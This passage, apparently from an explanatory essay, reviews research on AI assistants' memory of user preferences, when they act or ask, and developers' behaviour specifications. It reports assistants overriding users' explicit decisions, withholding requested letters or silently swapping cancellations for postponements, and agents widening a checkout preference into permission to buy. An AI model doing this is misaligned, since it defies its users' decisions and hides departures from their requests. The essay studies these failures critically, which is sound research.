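| Re-rating inferences, on top of named dimensions | +2.3 | +2.6 |

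Correction improved prediction in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, affirming or removing inferences about films made no detectable difference. Yet people in that group clearly preferred the profile that included their feedback, by an average of 1.07 on a six-point scale, and rated its predictions more accurate. This may be because they recognised many of the statements, which they had approved a few minutes earlier.

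Approval is therefore weak evidence that a profile predicts better. An assistant that marks an inference as "confirmed" after a person approves it should not treat the 95% as 100%. In addition, the version people judged in the study gave their feedback a fixed weight, while the accuracy figures in the table come from weights tuned afterwards. For the dilemmas, a lower weight than the fixed one predicted choices better.

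Feedback helped most when the system had seen only a few choices, and its advantage shrank as choices accumulated. This is a reason to show people inferences early, although early inferences are also the most likely to rest on a single occasion. The named dimensions predicted choices at least as well as ten dimensions without readable names, chosen purely to capture as much variation as possible. But the ten named film dimensions covered only about 15% of the variation in the descriptions, and people cannot correct a preference that none of the named dimensions describes.

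The experiments do not show whether a corrected preference lasts. People chose which film they would rather watch "right now", and the system predicted other choices they made in the same short session. The results are therefore relevant to the 0.95 in the aisle-seat example, but not to the 0.85.

### How a stored inference gains influence

How an assistant words a stored inference also affects how heavily it relies on that inference later. In *When Interpretations Persist*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in assistants that see what a person sees and track the person's gaze. Such an assistant might see someone look at a tomato and store the conclusion that they were preparing to cut it.

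The researchers gave a model questions about later moments in a video, along with its own records of three earlier moments. The moments stayed the same, but the form of the records varied. Some contained only the model's direct answer to an earlier question, and others a fluent interpretation. A third form listed separately what the model had observed, what it had inferred, what was uncertain and when the statement applied. The table shows how often the records changed the answer the model gave without any history:

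| Form of the records | Right answer became wrong, when all three records rested on errors | Wrong answer became right, when all three rested on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer only | 7.3% | 41.5% |
| Fluent interpretation | 13.7% | 50.6% |
| Observation, inference and uncertainty separated | 6.0% | 47.9% |

Fluent interpretations made good histories more useful and bad ones more harmful. About 29% of histories were entirely correct and 10% entirely wrong. Leaving out the mixed ones, fluent interpretations added roughly 2.6 helpful changes and 0.7 harmful ones per 100 cases, compared with direct answers. The harm would outweigh the benefit if each harmful change mattered over four times as much as a helpful one, which could easily be true of an assistant that spends money.

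Separating observation from inference avoided most of this trade-off. It reduced the harm to below the level for direct answers and kept most of the extra help. More ambitious interpretations also seemed riskier. Fluent records about visible objects turned a right answer wrong in 9.6% of cases, compared with 21.1% for records about what the person was doing and 24.3% for records about what they would do next, though there were only 37 of the last kind.

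In 117 cases where history had led the model to a wrong answer, Ding and colleagues changed one record. Correcting it restored the right answer 41% of the time, and deleting it did so 26% of the time. The test was somewhat biased towards correction, because the researchers could consult the true answer when they rewrote the record. Still, someone who finds a false statement in an assistant's memory may do better to correct it than to delete it.

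These results come from two fairly small models answering questions about videos, so the percentages do not carry over to travel preferences, though the mechanism probably does. A model has room to doubt a preference when its note reads "Looked up night trains twice in March, reason unknown", but not when the same two searches are recorded as "loves travelling by rail".

### When someone changes their mind

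An assistant can also use its stored understanding of a person against that person's current request. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) calls this relational schema lock-in. The assistant understands the new instruction and resists it, which goes beyond update failures where a model picks out the old value.

In Yang's main experiment, 360 Americans played an investor with $10,000 in a startup. Each chose their three strongest reasons for supporting it, wrote a letter recommending it to other investors with an AI assistant's help, and sent the letter. Then, in the story, the lead investor pulled out. All the participants chose to withdraw completely and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter. The assistant's replies were scripted, and came in six versions:

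| The assistant's response | Sent the cancellation letter | Finally said they would rather suspend than cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the letter | 88.3% | 43.3% |
| Reopened the decision, citing the person's own top reason | 46.8% | 64.5% |
| Reopened the decision without citing reasons | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Asked whether the person wanted to hear its view | 60.7% | 57.4% |
| Openly resisted, citing their shared history | 59.6% | 59.6% |
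| Wrote a letter suspending the investment instead | 11.7% | 70.0% |

Any resistance sharply reduced the share of people who carried out their decision, even though they could have got the letter at once by repeating the instruction. Quoting people's own reasons back at them had no detectable effect beyond that of a neutral challenge. The share who sent the letter was 8.2 percentage points lower when their reasons were quoted, with a 95% confidence interval from 25 points lower to 9 points higher. Being asked to reconsider may have mattered more than being reminded of their earlier reasons.

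The substituted letter was more troubling. Three quarters of the people who received it sent it, even though it kept the investment pending. Eleven of these 45 people said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. On average, participants rated this assistant no more inclined to question their decision than the one that simply obeyed.

There is a case for an assistant that objects. Even when it wrote the letter without comment, 43% of participants ended up preferring suspension, so many had not firmly decided to cancel. Asking "are you sure?" might have helped them. The money was also imaginary, and participants could only approve the letter, request changes or hold it. More of them might have read the letter closely with a real $10,000 at stake and a text box to reply in.

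Real models behave in similar ways. Yang had six of them talk with a simulated executive who had removed an employee called Alex. The executive then gave an instruction that went against the earlier conversation, such as to write an offer reinstating Alex. GPT-5.5 wrote what the executive asked for in all 45 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only 4. Yang also tested five of the models without any prior conversation, and they fulfilled all 130 requests. In another scenario, a founder talked through the concerns about taking a company public, decided against it, and asked for an email telling the board. The models did so cleanly in only 9 of 90 runs. In 36, they changed the decision to a pause or delay, and in the other 45 they withheld the email.

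Sometimes people want an assistant to hold them to an earlier decision. Yang describes a programmer who wanted to learn, and so told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for complete code, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted. The programmer had asked for that rule, whereas nobody in the investment experiment had asked to be held to their first opinion.

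### Why a preference is not a permission

A high value of *p* means that a person probably wants something, but not that the assistant has permission to get it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents whose behaviour depends on what they stored earlier, gives an example from online shopping. A person shows over many conversations that they like fast checkout, and the assistant gradually comes to treat this as permission to skip confirmation on a purchase.

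An assistant may correctly infer that a person likes fast checkout because they hate filling in forms. But that preference only concerns how to complete a purchase the person has already decided to make. An assistant that buys something unasked is wrongly treating it as permission to decide what to buy and how much to spend.

An assistant can go further than a person agreed to without making any single obvious mistake. It fills in the address because the person likes speed, then selects the saved card, then skips the summary page. Each step goes only slightly further than the last, and the person didn't complain about the previous one. But silence is poor evidence of consent, since the person may not have noticed that a page was missing.

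Ding and colleagues' survey proposes asking six questions about every stored item. Three of them matter most here:

- Authority: who or what permits this item to influence an action, and does the permission still stand?
- Scope: for which tasks, tools, people and times may the assistant use it?
- Actionability: is it evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to carry something out?

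In the checkout case, the assistant treats a preference that applies to the payment page as a policy for all purchases. Storing each item's type along with its content would make that change visible. The survey also recommends that an assistant never silently widen an item's scope in later processing, and never act on an expired permission.

Few researchers have studied when an inferred preference is enough to act on. Of the 435 works in the survey, 72 dealt with authority and 160 with revising stored items. Tests of personalization can even reward the wrong behaviour, because an assistant that keeps following a preference after the user retracts it can still score well on recall.

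According to the survey, neglecting authority is harmless only while the items an assistant stores have no serious consequences. This answers the objection that researchers may be right to neglect it, because most assistants serve one trusting user and most of what they store is disposable. The objection seems right for an assistant that remembers a favourite font, but not once the assistant holds a payment card.

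The act-or-ask threshold therefore applies only to actions the person has already allowed. If the person asks the assistant to book a flight for under 300 euros, it can use the threshold to decide whether to ask about the seat, but not to justify buying an unrequested trip to Milan because the person would probably enjoy it.

### Acting on inferences or asking for confirmation

People who want assistants to act more freely can point out that much of the value of delegating lies in not having to decide. Somebody who must approve every seat, meal and transfer has done most of the work of booking the trip. Asking can also change what people do. In Yang's experiment, asking people whether they wanted to hear the assistant's view reduced the share who sent their letter from 88% to 61%. Some of those who didn't send it had presumably changed their minds, but others may just have left the task unfinished.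 And if the person is offline, a fare can rise or an invitation can lapse before they answer.

However, the threshold depends on numbers the assistant has to estimate, and language models tend to overrate the evidence for what they claim about people. Suppose an assistant believes it is 99.6% sure when the true figure is 95%. With 100 euros at stake, it calculates an expected loss of 0.40 euros and goes ahead, but the real expected loss is 5 euros, ten times the cost of asking. It may also misjudge *L* because it doesn't know that this flight is the last one that would arrive in time for the wedding. A fixed rule to confirm anything expensive or irreversible doesn't depend on these estimates.

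The two sides disagree mainly about decisions between 2 and 100 euros. At 2 euros, hardly anyone would insist that the assistant ask. At 100 euros, the assistant would need to be 99.5% sure, which is far beyond the accuracy of the methods that researchers have tested on real people. At 10 euros, it needs to be 95% sure, which it might be about an aisle seat if the person chose one on each of the last dozen flights.

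Confirmation is also an unreliable safeguard. Participants in Yang's experiment had to approve the substituted letter before it went out, and 75% of them did. With only a "Confirm" button, people have to find the assistant's mistake themselves, whereas a message such as "I've assumed you still want an aisle seat, although this is an overnight flight" shows them the doubtful inference. Yang similarly recommends that an assistant disclose, outside the letter itself, any material departure from the user's request and get explicit approval for it.

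The assistant can often prepare an action and stop before the irreversible part. It can hold a fare for a day, or leave a reply in the drafts folder. The person still has to decide, but that takes a few seconds, and they can see exactly what they are deciding.

### What developers prescribe

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, takes a position between the two. In March 2026, OpenAI still said it expected its models to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling effects on the real world. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a revision in August 2026 mainly concerned other subjects, such as teenage users and false premises.

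When a request is unclear, the model should give a robust answer or make a safe guess, state its assumptions, and ask questions where appropriate. It should assume that people have the goals of an average, reasonable person, and avoid trivial questions. When it is acting for someone whose goals are unclear, it should be more cautious and minimise any irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. This approach is close to the threshold, but gives extra weight to irreversible losses.

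For longer tasks, OpenAI requires an agreed "scope of autonomy", which covers what the assistant may do, what it may spend and when it must stop to check. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, with everything booked through a saved account. The assistant replies with one message listing the flights, the hotel nights, a $4,000 total budget and a 24-hour limit, and says it will assume the user prefers non-stop flights. The user settles all of this in one reply. OpenAI warns against demanding confirmation for trivial actions, because people may get into the habit of approving everything.

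The same document treats preferences and permissions differently. A user's history can change some defaults, such as the tone of an answer, without an explicit request. But the assistant needs explicit approval to go beyond the agreed scope, even if doing so seems to be in the user's best interest. So if a user's history shows that they like fast checkout, the assistant could shorten its messages about a purchase, but it could not treat that preference as permission to buy.

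*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its model Claude, relies more on judgment than on recorded limits. Claude should attend to what people immediately want, the goals behind the request, and standards they might never think to mention. If someone asks it to fix one bug, it should point out others it notices but not necessarily fix them. It should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, without assuming too much about what the person "really" wants. According to the constitution, unnecessary questions during simple tasks make Claude annoying and less useful.

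Neither document gives a number for how sure a model must be. This is understandable because the right number depends on the stakes, but it leaves the model to estimate it. Both companies say that their models do not always behave as intended, and Yang's tests confirm this. According to the constitution, Claude can voice concerns about a decision that is the user's to make but should respect it. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 withheld 41 of the 45 letters in the scenario about Alex. OpenAI forbids its models to pursue goals that the user has not stated or implied, yet GPT-5.4 replaced the founder's decision with a postponement in 13 of 15 emails.

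The hardest cases for both documents are conflicts between a person's habits and their longer-term interests. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to care about people's long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic, and to encourage reliance on itself only where the person would endorse it on reflection. OpenAI's model may consider a user's long-term goals when giving advice, but must not act on them by itself. In OpenAI's example, it can suggest how to handle a difficult colleague but must never message the colleague on its own initiative.

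For a smoker who would vote for higher tobacco taxes, both approaches seem to rule out adding a carton to the weekly order just because the smoker usually buys one. They also seem to rule out quietly omitting a carton the smoker has asked for. The wish to quit is also an inference, possibly drawn from a single remark on a bad morning. The assistant can ask whether the smoker would like help quitting, and if the answer is no, it should place the order.
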